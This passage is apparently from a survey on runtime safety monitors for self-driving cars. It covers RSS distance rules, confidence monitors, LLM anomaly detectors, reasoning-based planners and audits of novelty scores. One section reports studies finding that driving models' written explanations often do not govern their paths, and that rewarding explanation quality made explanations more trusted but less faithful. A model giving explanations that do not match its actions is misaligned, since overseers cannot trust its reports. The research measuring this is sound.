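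Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. On an airfield, engineers have a painted line, a runway database and the option of halting. On a city street, no database gives the positions of pedestrians, and stopping can itself be dangerous.

### A rule for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to write such checks for public roads. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because one surrounded by traffic can't get out of the way. They aim for a car that never causes a crash, as long as other road users stay within reasonable limits. RSS turns five common-sense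 rules into mathematics. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others don't give it. It should be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The rule against hitting a car from behind assumes a worst case. The lead car brakes as hard as b_lead. The following car needs a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at a, and then brakes at b_own or harder. If the following car's speed is v_r and the lead car's speed is v_f, the smallest safe gap is

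d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_lead),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers during its response time. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has then reached, and the last is the lead car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_own = 4 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². The following car covers 10 + 0.25 metres while it responds and 21²/8 = 55.125 metres while it brakes. The lead car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore

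10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375, or about 40.4 metres.

Comparing where the two cars stop is enough. Once their speeds are equal, the following car is never slower than the lead car, because it brakes less hard, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. When it falls below d, the following car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way gets through each dangerous moment without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems. The proof covers motion along the lane and also applies to the code the researchers derived from the model.

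Every number in the formula is also an assumption. The safe gap grows to 45.4 metres if the lead car can brake at 10 m/s², and to 65.4 metres if it can stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a car that assumed instant stops would treat every car ahead as stationary and hold up normal traffic. They want regulators to choose the values, so the guarantee depends partly on a political decision about how badly other people can be expected to drive.

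### What the rule needs from perception

Training data doesn't appear in the formula, but the gap and the lead car's speed usually come from a learned perception component. If the lead car is travelling at 18 m/s and the component reports 20, the check accepts a gap of 40.4 metres when the safe gap is 45.1. If the component misses the lead car altogether, there is no gap to calculate, and the vehicle can drive into the car without failing the check. It can also hit the woman with the pushchair, whom perception labels as a street sign, without failing the check.

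The claim of independence therefore holds for the planner but not for perception. A rule like RSS can stop a dangerous plan even in a scene that resembles nothing in the recordings. This is an advantage over a novelty score, which might lead the vehicle to reject good plans in that scene too. But the rule works only if the vehicle has located the other road users correctly, so trusting it requires trusting the vehicle's measurements.

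### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) accept that every safety proof rests on assumptions, and they estimate during operation how likely those assumptions are to hold. They saw a gap in existing monitors, because nobody can say how far an out-of-distribution image of a stop sign undermines a proof that a car won't collide.

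Developers first verify the system under explicit assumptions and write a logical formula stating which combinations of those assumptions guarantee safety. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that outputs the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate the monitor, so that when it outputs 0.8, the assumption should hold 80% of the time. Finally, they combine the probabilities according to the formula. If safety requires two assumptions, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest combination is their product, 0.72.

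A related position paper, *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applies the idea to an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Two of its six assumptions are that errors in the measured distances to obstacles and to the pipeline stay below some bound. The relevant assumptions change with the situation. For example, while the vehicle detects no obstacle, whether it has missed one matters but the accuracy of its obstacle distances doesn't. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the combined confidence from being needlessly low.

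Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. One was an underpowered car that had to climb a hill within 110 steps. The other was the underwater vehicle, one of whose fins had a 33% chance of jamming. The product of two monitors' outputs predicted the car's safety with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the product scored 0.82 and the separate monitors 0.80 and 0.66. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%, so a broken assumption was a strong sign of failure in these systems.

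The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the word "proof" suggests. If each of two monitors can be wrong by up to 0.05, a combined confidence of 0.9 guarantees only a probability of 0.85² ≈ 0.72 that both assumptions hold. This bound is valid only if the assumptions fail independently at a given combined confidence. But murky water can blur a sonar image so that the vehicle both misses obstacles and misjudges distances, and according to the position paper, assumptions about the same component will almost always be correlated.

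The monitors still depend on similarity to data, because calibrating them requires recorded examples in which each assumption holds or fails. In the experiments, they were calibrated on half of the data and tested on the other half. A confidence of 0.9 is well founded only in conditions like those in the calibration set. This is still an improvement on checking whether an image resembles the training images, because an assumption such as "the distance error is below one metre" has a known connection to the safety proof and image resemblance does not.

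### When a better controller weakens its monitor

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) casts doubt on the idea that developers can verify a safety monitor once and then keep improving the controller. The researchers trained an end-to-end controller by reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages, C1 to C5. Their monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with lidar, a sensor the controller didn't use, and braked when one was too close for its relative speed.

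They combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios for each controller. Each controller first drove alone until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same drive with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. The monitor's coverage is the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented.

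The clearest comparison is between C2 and C5, the two safest controllers when driving alone.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, controller alone (C2 → C5) | Monitor's coverage (C2 → C5) | Crashes per km, with monitor (C2 → C5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
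| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the further training made the controller safer but the complete vehicle less safe. On average, the vehicle's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. A prediction for C5 that assumed the same coverage as measured with C2 would have been 0.107, which is 39% too low.

A drop in coverage doesn't by itself make a vehicle more dangerous. If a controller causes 100 hazards, 80 easy and 20 hard, a monitor that handles 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones leaves 8 + 18 = 26 crashes. If training removes 70 of the easy hazards, coverage falls from 74% to 37%, but only 1 + 18 = 19 crashes remain. If the new driving style also creates 10 more hard hazards, the controller causes 40 hazards instead of 100, but the vehicle crashes 28 times, more than before training. Something like this must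 have happened between C2 and C5.

The simulated car drove far worse than any real one, and C5 alone still crashed about once every 2.4 kilometres. The five stages came from one course of training, and the vehicle as a whole did improve during it, starting from 0.256 crashes per kilometre with C1. Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect exists and that developers may not assume it is absent when they argue that a vehicle is safe. They conclude that developers should test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller.

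This contradicts Hobbs and colleagues less than it seems to. If a backup controller can keep the vehicle safe from every state in the safe set, and the switching logic never lets it leave that set, coverage is 100% for any controller, and retraining does not change it. But a monitor on a real street depends on imperfect sensors and guesses about other people, so its coverage is lower, and it matters which hazards the controller creates.

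### Redundant sensing, blind spots and the driving record

Defenders of outside checks answer the objection about perception by proposing redundant perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. If each makes a dangerous error once in about 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers can check the two individual rates with around 100,000 hours of recordings. But if one in a hundred of the first subsystem's errors coincides with an error by the second, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, the joint error occurs once in about 3 million hours, roughly 300 times as often, and 100,000 hours of recordings would probably not contain one.

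Carmakers now pair end-to-end systems with this kind of redundancy. The chip company NVIDIA sells driving software with two parallel stacks. One is a safety-certified stack for perception and planning, and the other is an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a model that reasons about video and produces driving actions. According to NVIDIA, the end-to-end stack does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and a classical stack provides guardrails. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* also lists a "policy and safety evaluator", whose name suggests the switching logic of a Simplex design. NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing as well as in planning and execution. That is the right kind of answer to the objection, but its strength depends on how often the two stacks miss the same object.

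The rules can use worst-case assumptions for objects that no sensor can detect. Suppose a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. With the same response time, acceleration and braking as before, and a lead speed of zero, the RSS formula allows at most about 6.3 m/s, or 23 kilometres per hour. The vehicle must detect that the van blocks its view, but it doesn't need to have detected a pedestrian or trained on one at that spot. Such limits don't protect people in full view whom perception mislabels.

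Defenders can also point to the driving record, since miles on real roads test perception, planner and monitor together without assuming independence. Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues favour outside checks but don't think mileage can show that a vehicle is safe enough. Their target is one fatality per billion hours, a thousand times better than their figure for human drivers, and driving a billion hours at 30 miles per hour would cover 30 billion miles. They add that any change to the planning software would restart the count. A company that retrains its planner must therefore argue that the record of the old planner and monitor carries over to the new pair, and the record would not have carried over between C2 and C5.

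## The view that broad training and reasoning can replace a close match

People who favour broad training think a driving system can draw on knowledge from outside driving, as human drivers do. Most adults would keep well away from a burning car or turn around, even if they had never met one on the road, because they know what fire does. A rule about safe distances wouldn't stop a planner from driving past it. To give a system this kind of knowledge, developers first pretrain a large model on varied text, images and video, then adapt it to driving. If this works, how closely a scene resembles the driving recordings is a poor guide to how well the vehicle will handle it.

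On a modest reading of this claim, the burning car does have a match, but in the pretraining data instead of the driving logs. Similarity then matters as much as before, but the scene has to be compared with a larger collection of data. On a more ambitious reading, the model needs no match for the whole scene because it can combine what it has learned about the parts. For example, it might infer that traffic lights on the back of a lorry don't control anything, even if its training data contained no text about such a lorry or picture of one.

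### Judging whether a scene makes sense

The lorry is a real case, in which the inactive traffic lights it carried caused Tesla's Autopilot to disengage. In another case, pictures of stop signs on billboards made cars brake. The perception component was arguably right both times, since it did detect traffic lights and a stop sign. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such scenes semantic anomalies, which are unusual combinations of individually familiar things. A novelty score based on appearance can easily miss them.

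Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor checks the camera image twice a second. An object detector turns the image into a list of phrases, such as "image of a stop sign on a billboard", and a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, checks the list for anything that could make the car behave unsafely. The language model was not trained for this task. They tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator with 50 appearances of stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant in the next lane. They compared it with a Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain an object detector is.

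| Monitor | Semantic anomalies detected | False alarms on ordinary observations | Object detector's own errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% |

The language model and the Mahalanobis distance raised false alarms about equally often, so the gap between their detection rates, 92% and 48%, is informative. But false alarms were counted per observation, while an anomaly counted as detected if the monitor raised even one alarm while the anomaly was in view. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would also detect 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds, or ten observations, because 1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.92. A second run provides stronger evidence. Given perfect descriptions of the scene, the language model detected all 50 anomalies with 8% false alarms. Random alarms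 at that rate would detect only about 57% of anomalies in five seconds.

The last column, for which the researchers used different thresholds, shows the language model's limits. It depends on the description it receives, so it is unlikely to flag a bus that the object detector has missed. It also has no information about the weaknesses of the particular network it monitors. When Elhafsi and colleagues used it with a learned robot arm, it flagged 86% of the scenes that contained a confusing look-alike object, much as a person would. But the arm also failed in about 30% of the tasks with no such object, often for no visible reason.

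These scenes were unusual for the car's software but not necessarily for the language model. Two of the three kinds of anomaly recreate Tesla failures that people had already discussed online, so the model may have learned from those accounts. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests several newer models on real edge cases, but its findings are qualitative, so they don't show how often such a monitor would stop a car unnecessarily.

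### A fast alarm followed by slower reasoning

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, pair a fast model with a slower language model. The fast model turns each observation into an embedding, a representation of its meaning, and raises an alarm if that embedding is too far from the nearest stored embeddings from ordinary operation. The language model then decides whether the robot should carry on or switch to a fallback. Meanwhile, the planner keeps the robot on a path from which it can still reach every available fallback.

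The delay matters a great deal on a road. On a small onboard computer, detecting the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds, in which a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 1 metre. Querying GPT-3.5 over the internet took 3.1 seconds (62 metres) and querying GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds (378 metres), when both wrote out their reasoning. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop from that speed in 5 seconds, so a 19-second answer can help decide whether a stopped car should set off again, but it comes too late to steer around anything. Newer models may answer faster.

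In 500 simulated drone flights, the design always reached the landing place that the language model chose, while a planner that ignored the model's response delay did so in 23%. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, about half the time the researchers measured for GPT-3.5. Their theorem guarantees only that the drone can reach the chosen fallback, and the choice may be wrong. Given written descriptions of flights, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. In a physical test, a keyboard on the ground, an object the drone had no record of, set off the alarm. The drone still landed correctly, whereas a novelty monitor alone would have diverted it.

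The fast stage still tests similarity, and it did at least as well as general reasoning. On driving scenes in CARLA, embeddings from the language model Mistral detected 95% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate, while GPT-4, reasoning about a text description, detected 74% with a 19% false alarm rate. Mistral had the benefit of perfect object descriptions. Working directly from images, the embedding model CLIP detected 86% with a 5% false alarm rate, and the image version of GPT-4 detected 89% with a 10% false alarm rate when it reasoned step by step. These results suggest that broad pretraining can provide a better representation for measuring similarity.

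Training on a huge variety of pictures did not remove CLIP's need for local examples, though. When the stored images came only from routes that never passed an anomaly, CLIP's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%. The monitor compared each street with the stored drives, which now covered too narrow a range, so small visual differences on an unfamiliar street were enough to cause an alarm.

### Driving models that write out their reasoning

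In the designs above, the language model supervises a separate driving system. Developers can also build broad knowledge into the planner itself, as NVIDIA does in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A vision-language model receives camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, and writes a short explanation, for instance that the car should move right to avoid construction barriers. A second network then uses the model's internal representations of the images, motion and explanation to generate a path for about the next six seconds. The process takes 99 milliseconds.

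NVIDIA compared this model with one it had fine-tuned on the same driving clips without the written reasoning. The path error below is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of six proposed paths.

| Measure | Path only | Reasoning and path |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary scenes | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, challenging scenes | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Simulated drives that left the road | 17% | 11% |
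| Simulated drives with a close encounter | 4% | 3% |
| Simulated distance between events, counting only at-fault encounters | 0.86 km | 0.87 km |

Path error fell by about 5% in ordinary scenes and over 12% in challenging ones, as expected if the view is right. A third model, which named its next manoeuvre without giving reasons, had an error of 0.928 metres in the challenging scenes, so about half of the gain there came from naming the manoeuvre. A real vehicle also has to pick one path, and it may not pick the best of the six.

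The simulated drives are a more demanding, closed-loop test, but there were only 75 scenarios. The fall from 17% to 11% means about five fewer drives off the road, and the fall in close encounters means about one fewer. The at-fault distance hardly changed. The reasoning model seems to have stayed on the road more reliably, but the evidence that it avoided other road users better is weak.

NVIDIA used its own recordings and kept the test regions separate from the training regions, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the test clips. But the full collection holds 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities, so a construction site in a new city is still a familiar kind of event. The result supports the claim that reasoning helps with rare situations, though it is weaker evidence about situations that no recording contains.

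Roadworks also show how easily reasoning can be confused with a close match to the training data. *WorkDrive* (2026) proposes that a model plans better in out-of-distribution work zones when it reasons about cones, barriers and similar objects, and keeps that reasoning consistent with its path, than when it is trained on paths alone. But the model learns to do this from a collection of roadwork videos, so work zones are part of its training data, even if they may be out-of-distribution for an ordinary planner.

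### Generated scenes as training data

A developer who lacks recordings of a rare event can also simulate it. Waymo (2026) describes the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates interactive three-dimensional environments. According to Waymo, the simulator can produce events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* attributes the claimed advantage to Genie 3's training on a large and varied collection of videos, whereas most simulators in the industry learn only from a company's own drives. Waymo trained the model further to turn that knowledge into camera images and lidar measurements that fit Waymo's own sensors.

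Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo's driving technology trains on these rare scenarios. This use of broad pretraining is compatible with trusting a vehicle based on how closely a scene matches its training data. If developers add 10,000 generated elephants to the training data, they widen the training distribution so that more scenes with elephants match it.

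The match is then only as reliable as the simulator. If the generated elephants nearly always stand still, a planner could learn that it is safe to pass close by, and a real elephant would score as familiar just before it stepped into the road. Generated images also lack the path that a human driver would have taken, because nobody drove there, so developers have to supply the right answer through an expert's demonstration or a reward for safe driving. A convincing picture of an elephant shows that the simulator can generalize visually, but supporting a claim about driving requires a test on real encounters.

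### Similarity to data that nobody can inspect

To compute a novelty score, a developer has to decide which examples to compare a scene with. Alpamayo-R1 was trained on several datasets. Its vision-language model was trained on general data, then on 3.7 million questions about images and videos. NVIDIA then trained it on driving recordings, and after that on clips with written reasoning. A burning car may be common in the general data but absent from the driving clips, so the same scene can match one dataset well and another poorly. If the company that made the general model keeps its data secret, nobody else can calculate how well a scene matches that data.

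Access to the data would only partly solve the problem. A website's photograph of a burning car resembles the input x of a driving example but has no driver's path y. It may teach the network to recognise a fire but not how far away to stay. Very large collections also make a novelty score less useful, for the reason Pomerleau gave about training a network on every kind of road. If nearly every object is close to some picture in the data, the score will be low almost everywhere, including where the vehicle drives badly.

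Developers also need to know what is in the training data to fix failures. In the traffic-sign example from Hodge and colleagues, developers fix poor recognition of a sign by recording more images if the training data had too few, or by using a different model or training procedure if it had plenty. When a planner with secret pretraining data fails beside a burning car, developers can't easily tell which fix it needs.

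A match in the pretraining data also does not guarantee that the knowledge survives later training. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones on 7,285 questions about what causes a vehicle's behaviour. In a typical scene, the car proceeds because the light is green, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if he stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The researchers found that training for driving had lowered accuracy by 2 to 34 percentage points relative to the general models that the driving models were built on. They attribute the range mainly to differences in what the later training rewarded.

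The best of the 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than random guessing, which would score about 46% given the mix of two-way and four-way questions. The scenes come from nuScenes, a public collection, so some models may have trained on the same recordings. Familiarity with the scenes should have made the questions easier, which would be a serious reason to doubt a high score but makes the low scores more worrying.

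### Testing whether the stated reasoning governs the path

A planner that writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and then slows down may have slowed for another reason. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) proposes that driving models often learn to plan from shortcuts in the text they receive, and that the reasoning they write is a plausible-sounding by-product. In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4o false information in its text input. The model described the scene correctly but planned a path based on the false text.

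Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the reasoning itself. They took what a model had written about a scene, changed it, and had the same model produce a new path from the same images. Because any change of wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

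effect = (shift after the edit) − (shift after the paraphrase).

The next table gives this effect as a share of the shift when they blanked the cameras, calculated from their results on one set of recordings. "Decision rewritten" means, for example, that "nudge left" became "nudge right". The last column counts unedited scenes in which the model's stated decision was to move left or right and the path ended on that side.

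| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on the text's content. Alpamayo-1.5, which had extra reinforcement learning, was the most sensitive to a false decision, but deleting its reasoning changed its path no more than rewording it did. It could apparently plan just as well from the images in these scenes. When Manalu and colleagues erased an important object from the images instead, the object no longer appeared in the models' explanations, but the new path didn't always match the new explanation.

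The Alpamayo models look worst in the last column, where their stated direction predicted where the path ended no better than a coin toss. The measure may explain part of this. Suppose a car travels 60 metres along a road that bends left with a radius of 500 metres. The bend alone moves it 60²/(2 × 500) = 3.6 metres to the left. If the car also moves half a metre to the right around an obstacle, as stated, it still ends up 3.1 metres to the left, which would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA may be easier to score this way if more of its statements are about full turns. On another set of recordings, its left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart.

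Developers have a reasonable defence of the other results as well. If the cameras show a truck on the left, a planner should not follow an inserted sentence that tells it to move left, so a weak response to false text can be a safety feature. NVIDIA also reports that it can train the link between words and path. It rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for good reasoning and for agreement between the two, and the share of agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.85 while the path error of the model's most likely plan fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres. Reasoning can also improve a planner during training, by teaching it which parts of a scene matter, even if the text has little influence later. This would explain why NVIDIA's reasoning model did better in challenging scenes while Alpamayo-1.5's output hardly changed when its text was removed.

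Sceptics can answer that the agreement score comes from the same kind of rule that NVIDIA used as the reward, so it may overstate the improvement. They can also point out that when NVIDIA rewarded only good reasoning, the grade for the explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. A passenger or safety engineer who read those explanations would have trusted the planner more, even though it followed them less. Chembu and colleagues found no correlation across models between answering causal questions and planning the right path in a changed scene. With 13 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance, so this is weak evidence that no link exists. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a model that explains a strange scene well will also drive through it well.

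Some developers have responded by giving written reasoning a smaller role. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) uses language only as a training aid. Software identifies what the car did in a recorded drive, and vision-language models then suggest the reason that best fits the scene. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) replaces sentences with candidate actions. The planner proposes one second of driving, predicts how the surroundings would change, and continues from there before it commits to a path. By default, it does this along two alternative branches. Because the proposals use the same encoding as the final path, less can be lost between reasoning and driving. They are also harder for a person to read than sentences, so a runtime monitor would have to check the predicted movements.

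## Does a poor match predict driving errors?

Trust by match depends on the testable claim that driving errors become more likely as the match gets worse. This is clearly true on average. Xu's detector did worse at night, and the planners in the CARNOVEL trials often failed on roundabouts, which their training drives did not contain. But a runtime monitor has to identify the particular moments when the vehicle is about to make an error, which is much harder. The correlations described so far range from Pomerleau's 0.92 on one short drive to about −0.1 between the knowledge-graph score and planning errors.

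### SelfOracle

Some of the strongest evidence for the claim comes from a monitor called SelfOracle. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) tested it on three lane-keeping networks in a driving simulator. The networks and SelfOracle's autoencoder learned from sunny laps of three tracks. The researchers then ran 72 simulations of two laps each. Nine were sunny, and the other 63 added darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these, with the intensity rising and falling over a minute.

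SelfOracle's novelty score is the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error, averaged over several frames so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors on familiar images and set the alarm threshold at the value those errors should exceed only 5% or 1% of the time. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came within a window of about 3 seconds that ended more than 4 seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

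| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in sunshine | False alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

These results are for a variational autoencoder, which had an AUROC of 0.92. The paper's introduction gives a 77% detection rate with a 1% false-alarm rate, but the detailed results give 77% only for the looser threshold. At that threshold, 405 of the 1,432 alarms in changed conditions (28%) came before a failure. Another novelty score, based on the distance to the nearest training images in an image classifier's features, predicted only 33% of failures with about 10% false alarms.

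The paper also reports warnings up to 6 seconds ahead, with predictions only slightly worse than at shorter notice. This surprised the researchers, who suggest it may be partly because the simulated weather changed smoothly and was nearly always somewhat abnormal. If a car leaves the road in a snowstorm, an alarm 6 seconds earlier may just be a response to the snow. The experiment is good evidence that reconstruction error can indicate conditions in which these networks often fail, but weaker evidence that it can predict when a failure will happen within those conditions.

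*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested SelfOracle again on 265 failures. Some happened in extreme weather or darkness, some in milder weather, and some in ordinary sunshine with networks that the researchers had deliberately trained badly. The table compares SelfOracle with an ensemble of ten networks, averaging the results for predictions 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead.

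| Cause of the failures | SelfOracle: failures predicted | SelfOracle: alarms that were correct | Ensemble: failures predicted | Ensemble: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 95% | 72% | 100% | 42% |
| Milder weather | 84% | 44% | 92% | 96% |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 57% | 65% | 95% | 100% |

SelfOracle did best where the images had changed most. For the faulty networks, it predicted 82% of failures 1 second ahead but only 41% at 3 seconds. This is probably because a car drifting towards the verge records unusual images just before it leaves the road. In that case, the failure causes the poor match, so the warning comes late.

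Disagreement within an ensemble is itself a measure of match, so the ensemble's success doesn't count against trust by match, but it does suggest that reconstruction error is a poor measure. The ensemble apparently consisted of newly trained, sound networks that scored recorded images, so it didn't measure the faulty network's own uncertainty. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle, but this advantage would probably disappear with large modern planners. Two of the three researchers had also worked on SelfOracle, so this is not an independent replication.

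A test on a complete driving system was less favourable. *EvoEye* (2026) describes experiments with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. The monitors had to recognise when a collision was less than 3 seconds away. One monitor was modelled on SelfOracle but reconstructed the messages between Apollo's modules instead of camera images. Its AUROC was 0.58 when other cars cut in on a motorway and 0.71 at a junction without traffic lights for turning vehicles. A monitor trained on collisions reached 0.77 and 0.92 in the same situations.

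Even time to collision, a simple calculation of when two vehicles will meet at their present speeds, did better than reconstruction error at the junction, scoring 0.86, but it scored only 0.56 on the motorway. With thresholds chosen for about 5% false alarms, the reconstruction monitor caught 11% of the dangerous moments on the motorway and 23% at the junction, while the trained monitor caught 49% and 65%. All the situations came from the same ranges of speeds and positions, so the test contained no large shift that a novelty score could detect.

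### How the mix of test scenes changes the result

The same novelty score can look useful or useless depending on how much unfamiliar driving a test includes. Suppose a network fails in 2% of familiar scenes and 30% of scenes with heavy snow, and a novelty score perfectly separates the two groups but contains no other information about failure. Its AUROC for predicting failures depends on the share of test scenes with heavy snow.

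| Share of test scenes with heavy snow | AUROC for predicting failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.56 |
| 0% | 0.50 |

In the first case, about 94% of the failures happen in snow, while about 58% of the successes happen in familiar weather. The AUROC of a score with only two values is the average of these two shares, or 0.76. When only 1% of scenes have snow, most failures happen in familiar weather, where they get the same score as successes.

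This probably explains much of the gap between the SelfOracle and Apollo results. SelfOracle's tests were mostly in bad weather, whereas the Apollo tests varied familiar kinds of traffic. Neither mix of conditions matches a real fleet's driving, so a company can't use either AUROC to estimate how many of its own failures a novelty score would predict.

### An audit of the VAD planner

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared novelty scores and failure predictors on the same recorded scenes. It tested two systems, including VAD, an end-to-end planner, which it tested on the nuScenes recordings.

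For the novelty scores, they took VAD's internal features from the front camera and from its bird's-eye view, a representation of the surroundings seen from above. They reduced each set of features to 128 numbers and fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data. A new scene's novelty score was the negative logarithm of its probability density under this mixture.

A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path over the next 3 seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. Plans failed in 1,606 of the 5,119 test scenes (31%).

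| Information used | Type of monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features | Novelty score | 0.500 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Novelty score | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and route command | Failure predictor | 0.753 |
| Planned path and route command | Failure predictor | 0.815 |
| Planning features | Failure predictor | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, route command and planned path | Failure predictor | 0.900 |
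| Planning features, vehicle state, route command and planned path | Failure predictor | 0.890 |

The camera-based novelty score did no better than guessing, and the bird's-eye-view score was barely better. The best monitor used only 24 numbers describing the vehicle's motion, the command to turn or go straight, and VAD's planned path. If a vehicle rejected the 20% of plans that this monitor rated riskiest, the failure rate would fall from 31.4% to 17.1% among the remaining plans. With the monitor that used planning features alone, it would fall to 20.0%.

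The result counts against these novelty scores, but the definition of failure favours the winning monitor. Suppose VAD plans to drive 10% slower than the human did. If the human drives at 15 metres per second, the plan falls behind by 1.5 metres every second. The gap averages about 2.6 metres over the six points where the researchers compared the paths, and that counts as a failure. At 5 metres per second, the same 10% difference gives an average gap of about 0.9 metres, which doesn't. A monitor can therefore score well partly by recognising fast driving, even when the slower plan is safe.

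Advani and colleagues recognised that measuring disagreement with a human path was a problem, so they tried defining failure by physical danger. When failure meant coming within 1 metre of another road user, the monitor with vehicle state, command and path scored only 0.703, and the one with planning features scored 0.705. The first monitor had no information about where other road users were, so it could only learn which speeds and manoeuvres tend to bring the car close to them. When failure meant touching the edge of the road, the monitors scored 0.818 and 0.780. Advani and colleagues don't report novelty scores for either kind of danger, so the audit doesn't show whether a poor match predicts them.

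They also found that the high scores for predicting a wrong final heading came mostly from recognising turns. The route command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795, because the planner rarely gets its heading wrong on a straight road. Every monitor was close to chance among strongly curved paths, where most of these errors occurred. Turning plays the same role here as snow did in the earlier example.

The comparison in the table is also imperfect because the methods used different features. The failure predictor used VAD's planning features, while the novelty scores used camera and bird's-eye-view features, averaged over the whole image or the whole surroundings. Averaging discards much of the information about where things are, so a pedestrian on the pavement and one in the road could look similar. A novelty score based on the planning features might have done better.

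### The same audit on a lane-mapping network

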